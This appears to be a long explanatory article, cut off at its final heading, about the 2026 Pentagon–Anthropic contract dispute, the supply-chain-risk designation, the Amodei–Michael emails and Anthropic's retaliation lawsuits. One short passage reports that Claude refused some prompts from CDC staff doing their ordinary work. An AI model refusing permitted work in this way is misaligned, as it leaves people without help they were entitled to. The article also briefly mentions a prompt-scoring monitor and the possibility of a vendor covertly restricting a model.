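# What the Pentagon–Anthropic emails show about the motive for the supply-chain-risk label

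## The dispute, the label and the two lawsuits

On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the American AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is a finding that buying from a company could let an adversary sabotage or subvert national security systems, and it bars the company from certain defense work. Officials typically reserve it for foreign adversaries. As of September 2026 Anthropic was the only American company to have received it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

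The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk at the end of a contract dispute. Anthropic would not let the military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said so in public. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government had punished it for its speech. Government lawyers answer that the Pentagon had lost trust in a supplier whose products it cannot fully inspect. Emails between Amodei and the Pentagon official Emil Michael, which became public on 30 June 2026, are part of the evidence on which account is true.

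### The contract and the two limits

Claude is a family of large language models, which learn patterns from very large datasets and use them to write text or, when given tools, carry out tasks. US intelligence and defense agencies have used it since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War, the name in the court papers) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into its work. These facts, and most of those that follow, come from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In its *Complaint* (2026), Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified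 systems.

The two limits were in force throughout. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing these limits and cannot see how the department uses the model. Amodei argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

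In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. He had become known a decade earlier as an aggressive dealmaker at Uber, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026).

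On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum ordering the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". From then on Michael was negotiating under a written order from his superior. The memorandum covers every vendor and came weeks before Amodei's public refusal, so it would be hard to call the demand a reaction to that refusal, but the penalty still needs explaining.

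Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on 26 February that the military had no interest in either forbidden use: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to letting any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). Anthropic objected that the legal language in the department's last draft would let officials set the safeguards aside at will.

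### From the ultimatum to the lawsuits

- 24 February: Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. By Heck's undisputed account he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", and made no complaint that the model was unsafe or compromised. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
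- 26 February: Amodei rejected what the Pentagon had called its "best and final" offer, as Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, reported. In a public statement he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, and called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its product as essential. Michael then accused him on X of having a "God-complex".
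- 27 February: At 3:47 p.m., with the deadline still more than an hour off, President Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to apply the label, and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.
- 2 March: Michael's four-page risk analysis, the Michael memo, bears this date.
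- 3 March: Hegseth signed the designation.
- 4 March: Anthropic received the department's letter. The same morning Michael wrote to Amodei about draft contract language, saying "I think we are very close here" (the 4 March email).
- 5 March: Amodei announced that Anthropic would go to court. The department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.
- 9 March: Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

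The order of these events matters to the argument over motive because the department's memo giving its reasons came three days after Hegseth announced the result. Judge Lin pointed out that the memo postdates two of the three actions Anthropic challenged (Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the formal designation). Hegseth's post ended by calling the decision final, though it was worded as an instruction to designate, and an official can announce a decision before doing the paperwork.

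### Two labels and two courts

Hegseth applied the label twice, under two different laws, and each law leads to a different court.

The law behind the California case is Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252), *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. This defense procurement statute grew out of worries in Congress in 2010 about a globalised technology industry and the security of military networks. Under its definition, a supply-chain risk exists where "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on it or degrade it. The department's 2012 instructions described the people to worry about as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The secretary may exclude a risky source from contracts and subcontracts involving such systems, and may also limit what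 the department discloses.

Before ordering an exclusion, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and notify committees of Congress. Department regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The analysis attached to Anthropic's designation came from Michael, who holds a different post.

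Section 3252 is much narrower than Hegseth's post of 27 February. It does not let the secretary control other agencies' purchases or stop defense contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The day after the letter arrived, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the statute was narrow and that the vast majority of them were unaffected. At the summary judgment hearing in July, Justice Department lawyer James Harlow conceded that Hegseth had no authority beyond the procurement actions in the statute, according to the live account by Parloff (2026), *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

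The second label rests on Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), which Congress enacted in 2018 as part of a law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. Hegseth made that determination on 3 March as well, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The head of any executive agency can use Section 4713, whereas Section 3252 is a defense power. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first make a joint recommendation that includes a review of any risk assessment, though the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* has an exception for "an urgent national security interest". The administrative law blog Notice & Comment called the statute "rarely used" and said the department had chosen it over the ordinary ways of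 winding down a contract.

Anthropic had to split its challenge between two courts. As Parloff explains, challenges under Section 4713 must go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. No such rule applied to the Section 3252 label, so Anthropic challenged it in the federal district court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's post. The department reaffirmed its designation on 3 June. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that the company filed a second petition in Washington against that decision and asked the court to join the cases. The constitutional claims in Washington and California overlap heavily. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, both the Washington petition and the California complaint alleged First Amendment retaliation.

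Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026 and set aside the Section 3252 label. But on 25 September a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Section 4713 label, as Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

### The test for retaliation

First Amendment retaliation occurs when the government punishes a person or company for speech that the Constitution protects. Judge Lin took the test from earlier decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" (discourage an ordinary speaker from continuing), and that the speech was "a substantial motivating factor" in what the government did. If a plaintiff shows all three, the government must prove that it would have taken the same action even if it had no wish to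 retaliate. Proving that it could have taken that action on lawful grounds is not enough.

The government did not dispute that measures on this scale would chill an ordinary speaker. It did argue that the case involved only a negotiating position, not speech. Judge Lin rejected that argument because Anthropic had explained its limits and its reasons for them, and the subject was of great public concern. That left the question of why officials acted, which the test addresses in two steps. The plaintiff must first show that its speech was a substantial motive, and the government must then show that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

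For weeks Amodei told Michael by email that Anthropic would keep the two limits, and on 26 February he said the same publicly. The label followed within days. Nobody disputes that the department may choose its suppliers, or drop one whose terms it dislikes. If Hegseth applied the label because Anthropic would not sign, the retaliation claim is very weak, even if the penalty was far too harsh and illegal for some other reason. If he applied it because Amodei had criticised the department in public, the claim is strong, even if the department had good grounds to stop buying Claude. The timing alone doesn't show which reason he had. The private emails attracted so much interest because they cover a period when Anthropic was already refusing but the quarrel was not yet public.

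Harlow argued that the *Pickering* framework applied. Under it, courts weigh the speaker's interest against the government's, and they give the government more latitude over the speech of its employees and some contractors than over the speech of the general public. On his account, the plaintiff would still have to make the initial showing, so the court would need to make a finding about motive whether or not *Pickering* applied.

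Anthropic's remaining claims do not depend on motive. It argued in California that the Fifth Amendment entitled it to a hearing before the penalty, and that Hegseth had ignored the definition and procedures in Section 3252. A judge could accept both arguments and still believe that the department acted out of sincere but badly documented fear. Motive does matter in deciding whether security was the real reason for the label or a pretext.

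### How the emails became public

The emails became public when the Defense Department filed them on the public docket of the California case, not through a leak. When a company challenges an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the judge reviews the decision against the administrative record, the file of documents that the agency certifies as its basis. The department compiled that record, and the emails between Amodei and Michael fill its first 46 pages, cited by their stamped page numbers as AR 1–46.

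The Wall Street Journal reported the emails first. Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026), in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*, wrote on 2 July that the emails had appeared "in a court filing late Tuesday", which was 30 June. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) gives the same day. Judge Lin cites docket entries 210 and 233 for the certified record but dates neither. The Clearinghouse lists entry 225, a brief from former judges, under 26 June. Courts number entries in order of filing, so 210 must have been on the docket by that date, and the 30 June filing was almost certainly 233.

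The record is an odd collection for a finding about sabotage. The Michael memo takes up four pages (AR 213–16), while an essay Amodei published in January, on the risks of AI in surveillance and weapons among other topics, takes up 88. An interview he gave to the New York Times takes up about 50 more, and there are also news reports on the dispute. The inclusion of a document does not prove that Hegseth relied on it, so the file is not necessarily a list of what angered the department. One item, an article about a memo Amodei had sent to his staff, is dated 4 March in the department's own index, a day after Hegseth signed.

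The emails are limited as evidence because two negotiators wrote them for each other to read, and neither Hegseth nor Trump took part. Michael's emails still matter a good deal because he also wrote the memo that the Section 3252 label is based on.

Anthropic had filed the most quoted message, the 4 March email, with the court months before the summer, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted it on 26 March. Judge Lin cites Anthropic's exhibit for it, not the department's record. The June filing added the correspondence that led up to the email, which begins on 4 December 2025.

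## What the emails say, from December to March

From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei and Michael argued about the two limits and traded contract drafts by email. Michael could be curt, but Judge Lin called the private negotiations "staid and respectful" and noted that nobody disputed this. Heck, whom Amodei copied on at least one message, described them as "cordial".

Judge Lin gives page numbers for the emails she cites but few dates. The pages seem to run from newest to oldest, as in a printed email thread. Amodei's proposal of 15 January is at AR 10–11, and an exchange about press coverage in January and February is at AR 3–4. This order gives approximate dates for some undated messages. The wording of several others comes only from The Next Web, which quoted them after the June filing.

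### December: two concerns and an emergency exception

Amodei named two concerns in his message of 4 December, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he and Michael were still arguing about them at the end of February. Michael also met Anthropic's leaders that day to negotiate. A later email has the subject line "Re: Thank you for the meeting and next steps", so the thread may have begun as a follow-up to that meeting.

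The talks had already produced one serious quarrel, though not by email. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Michael put a hypothetical question to Amodei in early December and was outraged by the answer. In the hypothetical, hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States, and Anthropic's models could help to stop them.

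Michael gave the court his own account of the 4 December meeting in a declaration dated 24 March. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for permission to go beyond one of the limits. This may be the same conversation that Albergotti described.

Judge Lin saw the phone call as part of an offer by Anthropic to allow exceptions. Michael saw it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations, a phrase he later used in his memo. Both descriptions can fit the same proposal, because an emergency exception loosens a ban but someone has to grant it. A commander facing incoming missiles would not want to wait for a software company's approval. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei said the company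 had never tried to limit the military's use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

Michael also objected on principle, and no exception could have resolved that objection. He argued that the government, rather than individual companies, should have the final say over how it uses the technology, according to an unnamed person who described the discussions to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Why Amodei wanted the two limits

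Amodei had two arguments against using Claude for mass surveillance, one about the law and one about the model. Judge Lin cites an email (AR 1) and a declaration by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, together for both arguments, so some of the exact words may be Kaplan's.

Anthropic's legal argument was that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. In its statement of 26 February, it gave the example that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little alone, but AI can automatically assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do so for a great many people. A contract permitting "all lawful uses" would permit this. According to The Next Web, Amodei told Michael by email that the problem with the standard was that US law does allow domestic surveillance.

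Parnell's public assurance that the military had no interest in mass surveillance did not settle the matter. If "mass surveillance" means only what the law already forbids, his assurance does not cover buying and analyzing commercial data, the practice that worried Amodei.

The other argument was that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". This could happen even if the user were an official with a lawful and narrow purpose. Better engineering could in principle remove that danger, but it would not close the gap in the law, which would matter more with a more capable model.

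On weapons, Amodei argued (AR 2) that language models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision. In lethal autonomous warfare, such an error could kill people before anyone noticed it. Amodei did not reject every use of autonomy in weapons. In its statement of 26 February, Anthropic called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital.

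### January: the "revised POV" and the guardrail proposal

Little happened for several weeks after the first exchange. Ramkumar and colleagues reported that Amodei fell ill in December, which helped delay the talks, and that Michael wrote on 14 January to check in after the holidays. The Next Web reported that Michael hoped the two sides were getting closer to discussing Anthropic's "revised POV".

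The phrase is friendly, but it implies that Anthropic would change its point of view. Hegseth had issued his order on "any lawful use" five days earlier.

Amodei replied the next day with a detailed explanation of the guardrails Anthropic proposed (AR 10–11). For this military version of Claude, they had to be mostly contractual promises. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, but the military version has only a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

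At the end of the January proposal, in a passage Judge Lin quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic offered its terms "with tremendous respect and deference" for the department's expertise. He said the terms came from the company's knowledge of its models, including their "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

He presented the limits as a manufacturer's advice about what its product can safely do. Anthropic's usage policy similarly describes forbidden uses as "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". That description fits the weapons limit well but the surveillance limit less well, because the argument that the law has fallen behind technology is a judgment about public policy, and the department could fairly answer that such judgments belong to Congress. In his declaration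 to the court, Kaplan went further than the January email, saying that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

The emails also covered more ordinary business. Staff at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the commercial model, had found that Claude refused some of their prompts. The email at AR 8 reports that the issue "is now almost resolved". Government lawyers later cited this episode repeatedly in their briefs.

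### Early February: "just not workable"

Michael rejected the guardrails on 4 February. He called them "just not workable" and said the company had "one more chance to align on core principles", and that the relationship would end if it did not. He added, "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive." The Next Web reported these words.

The last remark was Michael's response to a distinction Amodei had tried to draw between defensive and offensive weapons. Michael said the military does not sort its weapons this way at all. The distinction would have partly addressed his missile hypothetical, since shooting down an incoming missile is clearly defensive, and it would have given the department some autonomous systems but not all. But it is hard to write into a contract, because the same interceptor, drone or targeting software can protect a city or support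 an attack, and someone would have to decide which it was doing.

His "one more chance" came almost three weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February. The threatened consequence was the end of the relationship, which is what a supplier normally risks when it refuses a customer's terms.

In another message (AR 7), Michael referred to "the threat environment" and the need for "trust". Judge Lin, who calls the passage "elliptical", reads it as asking Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". The government's lawyers read it differently. If the pages run from newest to oldest, Michael wrote the message after the January proposal, perhaps in early February.

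Amodei wrote more than once that if the department decided Anthropic was the wrong vendor, the company would help remove Claude from the department's systems (AR 2 and AR 29). The offer had practical value because a sudden removal could have disrupted work on classified systems. When Hegseth announced the label on 27 February, he ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months to allow a smooth change of suppliers, which Amodei had already offered to help with.

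### Mid-February: press "noise" and a clarification

By mid-February, Michael and Amodei were both writing about the press. Newspapers had been describing the negotiations since January, citing "people familiar with the matter", and Amodei had given his interview to the New York Times on 12 February. In the emails at AR 3–4, both discuss the "noise", and Amodei expresses displeasure at public statements by "senior administration officials".

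Judge Lin does not say which statements he meant. One possibility is Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published on 15 February, in which "a senior administration official" said that the Pentagon was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic. According to the article, the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations.

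Amodei wrote to Michael at 10:27 that Sunday night, copying Heck. *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening, in which Amodei thanked Michael for his last message and offered "a few points of clarification", because he thought some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language".

The two sides were still exchanging contract text eleven days after Michael's "one more chance". Amodei was also treating the disagreement as partly a drafting problem, in which lawyers' wording had hidden what Anthropic was asking for. That was hopeful, since Michael had said on 4 February that the two sides differed on core principles.

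### The last drafts

Hegseth argued the department's case himself at a meeting with Amodei and Heck on 24 February. He told them that the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. The two sides still continued to exchange drafts.

Amodei objected that the department's proposed language seemed to "completely remove our redlines", in a message that The Next Web quotes without a date. The article says he wrote it the day before Hegseth designated the company. If that refers to Hegseth's post of 27 February, Amodei wrote on 26 February, the day of his public refusal. If it refers to the formal designation, he wrote on 2 March, the date on the Michael memo. The earlier date is more likely, because Anthropic complained publicly on 26 February that the department's latest wording would let officials set the safeguards aside.

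A draft could mention the limits and still remove them by adding a qualifier. According to a press account excerpted in Briefly's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*, which does not draw on the emails, the Pentagon would promise not to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, then qualify the promise with phrases such as "as appropriate". Such a phrase lets the department decide when its promise applies, so the contract would not stop surveillance that officials thought appropriate.

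By this stage the two sides were closer to agreeing on contract terms than their public statements suggested. The department was willing to put language about surveillance and autonomous weapons into the contract, and Anthropic had given up most of its other restrictions. They still disagreed about whether that language would bind the department when it wanted to do something lawful that Anthropic had ruled out. Amodei thought the limits would be meaningless if the department could waive them, while Michael thought binding limits would give a company power over military decisions.

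According to the account in Briefly, Anthropic found out on Friday afternoon, evidently 27 February, that the department still meant to have Claude analyze data gathered in bulk from Americans, which could include their questions to chatbots and their Google searches. Anthropic had given a similar example in its public statement the day before. If the account is right, Amodei was worried about a kind of lawful surveillance that the department actually wanted to carry out.

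The correspondence outlasted the public break. Amodei sent at least one more draft, because Michael thanked him for it in the 4 March email.

### What the emails do not contain

The emails contain no internal Pentagon discussion of the label. They do not show who first proposed it, what other penalties officials considered, or what Michael told Hegseth about the negotiations. Agencies usually leave internal deliberations out of an administrative record, so this gap is not suspicious in itself. But it leaves only Michael's memo and later declarations as evidence of his private view of Anthropic, and he wrote those to justify a decision.

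Judge Lin found no discussion in the record of a supply-chain risk, or of Anthropic being untrustworthy, until after the press had reported on the negotiations. Hegseth was the first to raise the label, at the meeting on 24 February. Lin also found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, which was the main danger described in Michael's memo.

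Some of the memo's other complaints are about conversations outside the emails. The claim that Anthropic demanded an "approval role" rests on Michael's account of the December meeting. The memo also complains that an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael's declaration traces this to a remark that an unnamed executive made to a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, the morality of the operation or Claude's ability to do the job. According to Heck's declaration, which the government did not dispute, Amodei told the department before 27 February that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

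## Anthropic's case: the label punished speech

Anthropic sued almost four months before the emails became public, so its lawyers first built the case on officials' public statements. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says the department forced the company to choose: it could give up its position on AI safety and supply Claude on terms it considered unsafe, or the government would harm its business. According to the complaint, Anthropic kept to its position and officials carried out the threat.

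Anthropic does not ask any court to make the department buy Claude. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit in April, lists the ordinary ways to drop a supplier. The department can end a contract whenever that is "in the Government's interest", negotiate with a main contractor to remove a subcontractor, or award no new work. Hegseth instead used Section 4713, which, as far as Anthropic knows, no agency had publicly used before. The government had used the wider 2018 law only once, against a Swiss company with Russian backing.

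The lawyers treat this disproportion as evidence of motive, since an official who only wanted a different supplier did not need such a severe measure. The inference is fair, but an official can overreact to a refusal as easily as to criticism.

### What Anthropic counts as speech

Amodei's public statements are the easy part of Anthropic's case, because American law protects few kinds of speech more strongly than opinions about how a government should use its power. In his January essay he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". On 12 February he spoke to the New York Times on the same subject. In his statement of 26 February he wrote that in a few cases AI "can undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

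The emails are harder to classify, because Amodei was bargaining over a contract when he wrote them. Anthropic's lawyers rely on *Janus* (2018), a Supreme Court case about public-sector unions. The Court held that a union's positions in bargaining with a government are speech, because such bargaining often touches on disputed policy questions. Anthropic argues that its positions in a negotiation about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are speech for the same reason.

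Anthropic's lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that this negotiation was speech because of its subject and because Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as to profit. They did not ask the court to hold that every negotiation with the government is speech. Their first fallback argument was that refusing the department's terms was conduct meant to convey a message, which the First Amendment can protect as it protects flag burning. Their second was that trying to persuade an official to accept the limits falls under the right to petition the government.

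Anthropic's argument depends heavily on whether the emails count as speech. If only the public statements do, the government can answer that it was reacting to the refusal. That answer is weaker if the emails count too, because Amodei gave his refusal and his reasons in the same messages. But most suppliers who turn down a contract term give reasons, so a broad version of this argument would turn many failed negotiations into constitutional cases. Anthropic limits the argument by conceding that the department could have walked away and objecting only to the additional punishment.

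### The posts of 27 February

Plaintiffs in retaliation cases often have to infer an official's motive from timing, but Trump and Hegseth both published an explanation along with the penalty.

Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by people who had no idea about the real world. He wrote that its "Leftwing nut jobs" had made a "DISASTROUS MISTAKE" in trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department and make it obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the six-month phase-out.

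Hegseth opened by accusing Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He said the company had tried to "strong-arm the United States military into submission" and had covered the attempt with "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about the dangers of AI. He called this "a cowardly act of corporate virtue-signaling" and said Anthropic's stance was "fundamentally incompatible with American principles". He wrote that the department would move to "a better and more patriotic service".

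In their June motion for summary judgment (a final ruling without trial), Anthropic's lawyers said the administration had been "remarkably transparent" about its "campaign of retaliation", according to Law360's *Anthropic Seeks Summary Win Over DOD In Security-Risk Row*. In the American Enterprise Institute article *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation*, Calvert (2026) judged that the two posts would probably help the company if its allegations held up.

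The complaint also draws on recent rulings that blocked Trump's orders against law firms. Anthropic's lawyers, at WilmerHale, won one such ruling for their own firm in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Taps Trump-Targeted Law Firm to Fight Blacklisting* reported that they cited the decision in favor of another firm, Perkins Coie, to argue that a measure designed to "punish ideological disagreement" is by its nature a response to protected speech. On this view, Hegseth came close to admitting that the label was a response to protected speech when he referred to "Silicon Valley ideology" and "ideological whims."

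Some of the words support Anthropic better than others. "Virtue-signaling" means displaying one's morals to an audience, and "rhetoric" refers to speech, so neither fits a private position on a contract very well. "Arrogance" is weaker evidence, because a customer may also find a refusal arrogant. "Strong-arm" is ambiguous, because Trump tied it to the terms of service, which are part of the contract, while Hegseth tied it to rhetoric and virtue-signaling.

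Hegseth also complained about the contract, writing that the department "must have full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose and that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. The posts are therefore strong evidence that both men disliked Anthropic's views, but weaker evidence that this dislike, rather than anger over the contract terms, led to the label.

Anthropic collected other remarks in its complaint:

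- In mid-February a source in the department told Axios that it was close to calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand like this".
- Another official told Axios that the problem with Amodei was that "with him, it's ideological".
- Two department officials told the news site Defense One that Hegseth's order was ideological. One of them, whose job is to assess supply-chain threats, said there was "no evidence of supply-chain risk".
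- Trump told Politico in March that he had fired Anthropic "like dogs, because they shouldn't have done that".

Apart from Trump, these speakers are anonymous, and nothing shows that they had a part in Hegseth's decision. Trump did not explain what "that" was. The threat to make Anthropic "pay a price" is good evidence that someone in the department wanted to punish the company, but "forcing our hand" sounds more like a complaint about the refusal than about criticism. The threat came ten days before Amodei's statement of 26 February, so that statement cannot have prompted it, but the essay, the interview and the press coverage in January and early February could have.

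### What the emails add

Hegseth wrote publicly that American troops would never be "held hostage" by a technology company. In the private emails, Amodei explains his two limits, defers to the department's military expertise and offers to help it move to another supplier. That offer contradicts the claim that Anthropic was holding the department hostage. Michael's sharpest message, in early February, threatened only to end the relationship.

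If Amodei did not bully anyone in private, "strong-arm" probably referred to public pressure that angered Trump and Hegseth, an inference that Judge Lin accepted. The timing in the emails also helps Anthropic, because it had been refusing the same two uses for weeks and the Pentagon had responded in private by continuing to bargain.

Even a polite refusal puts pressure on a customer that needs the supplier. By Anthropic's account, Claude was the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, and the complaint quotes an official who said of the company, "we need them and we need them now". Amodei's offer of a smooth transition reduced the pressure but didn't remove it, since replacing Claude would take months. Hegseth could have felt strong-armed by the refusal alone.

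Anthropic also uses the emails in two ways that fit together awkwardly. It says they are protected speech and among the things the government punished, but it also cites them to show that its private refusals had not brought punishment. Anthropic does not have to choose between these arguments at the first step of the test, because showing that any of its protected speech was a substantial motive shifts the burden to the government. But the second argument is more persuasive, and it makes the public statements the more likely cause.

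The comparison is most of what the emails add to Anthropic's case. The hostile language that Anthropic's lawyers quote comes from the posts and from the Michael memo, which counts the company's public statements against it. The most similar language in the emails is in the February exchange about press "noise". On their own, the emails would show an ordinary negotiation that was going badly.

### Why a saboteur would have signed

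Anthropic's lawyers also attack the department's stated reason, arguing that the security finding was a pretext if nobody really feared sabotage. In the April brief they wrote that "a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Department's contract terms" and then subverted its systems in secret. Michael Mongan, Anthropic's lead lawyer, repeated the argument at the hearing on 30 July. In Parloff's paraphrase, a saboteur would be least likely to take a principled public stand on how the military may use the product, and would instead "promise anything" and carry out the sabotage.

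The argument, which is hard to rebut on its own terms, is that a secret enemy needs access and trust, and Anthropic risked both by objecting openly. Amodei's offer to leave supports this argument, because an infiltrator would be unlikely to volunteer to give up his position. Anthropic had also proposed contract language disclaiming any veto over military operations.

The lawyers add that officials did not act as though they feared sabotage. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. According to a press report cited in the complaint, the military used the company's tools in a major air attack in Iran within hours of the posts. Mongan also told Judge Lin that the government had changed its story, a shift he called "powerful evidence of pretext". The department first warned that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. But after the company showed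 that it had no such access, government lawyers began to stress what it might build into a model before delivery.

This argument works best against the idea that Anthropic is a hidden enemy. It works less well against the fear that a company with strong moral views might one day put an undisclosed restriction into a model because it thought that was right, since such a company might well announce its principles first, as Anthropic did.

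Disproving the sabotage theory would not establish the real motive either. Anthropic's April brief quotes an earlier filing in which the government said that if Anthropic had accepted the department's term, "the challenged actions would not have occurred". Anthropic considers this a damaging admission, since signing a contract would not stop a saboteur. But the same sentence supports the government's claim that it acted because Anthropic refused to sign. Anthropic's lawyers wrote in the same brief that the disagreement over terms "drove" the designation. That is consistent with their retaliation claim only because they also argue that the company's negotiating position was speech.

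### The briefs in support

Dozens of outside groups and individuals backed Anthropic with amicus briefs, which give a court the views of people who are not parties to the case. The supporters included former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of rival AI companies. When Anthropic filed its April brief in Washington, nobody had filed an amicus brief there for the government. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) asked the D.C. Circuit for permission to support Anthropic's request for early relief. A free-market group also supported the company in California, according to Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026).

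Many of the briefs are about the chilling effect, the danger that others will keep quiet after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations for government contractors told Judge Lin that the measures had left "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". That fear bears more directly on speech than the lost business, which is mainly a commercial harm, because a contractor that expects the same treatment has a reason not to criticize the department.

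In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies wrote that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, joined a group of researchers who backed Anthropic's two limits on their merits. The researchers argued that current AI cannot safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting. Dean's support is notable because Google competes with Anthropic, but Google also owns at least 10 percent of the company.

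The government did not dispute the chilling effect, so these briefs strengthened a part of the retaliation claim that Anthropic was already winning. They mostly describe the label's effects rather than the reason for it.

Five groups, including the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, told Judge Lin that she "need not guess" at the motive because the Pentagon had announced it (FIRE, 2026). Their evidence was the posts, Michael's "God-complex" remark and his memo, none of which came from the emails.

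FIRE also went further than Anthropic, arguing that the values Anthropic trains into Claude are protected expression, much like a newspaper's choice of what to print, so a demand to remove safeguards is a demand to change what the company says. It added that even an ordinary decision to stop buying Claude would be suspect if officials made it in retaliation. Judge Lin did not need to rely on the first argument, because she found protected speech in what Anthropic had said about its limits. The second goes beyond Anthropic's position, since the company has said throughout that the department was free to stop doing business with it.

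## The government's case: refusal and lost trust

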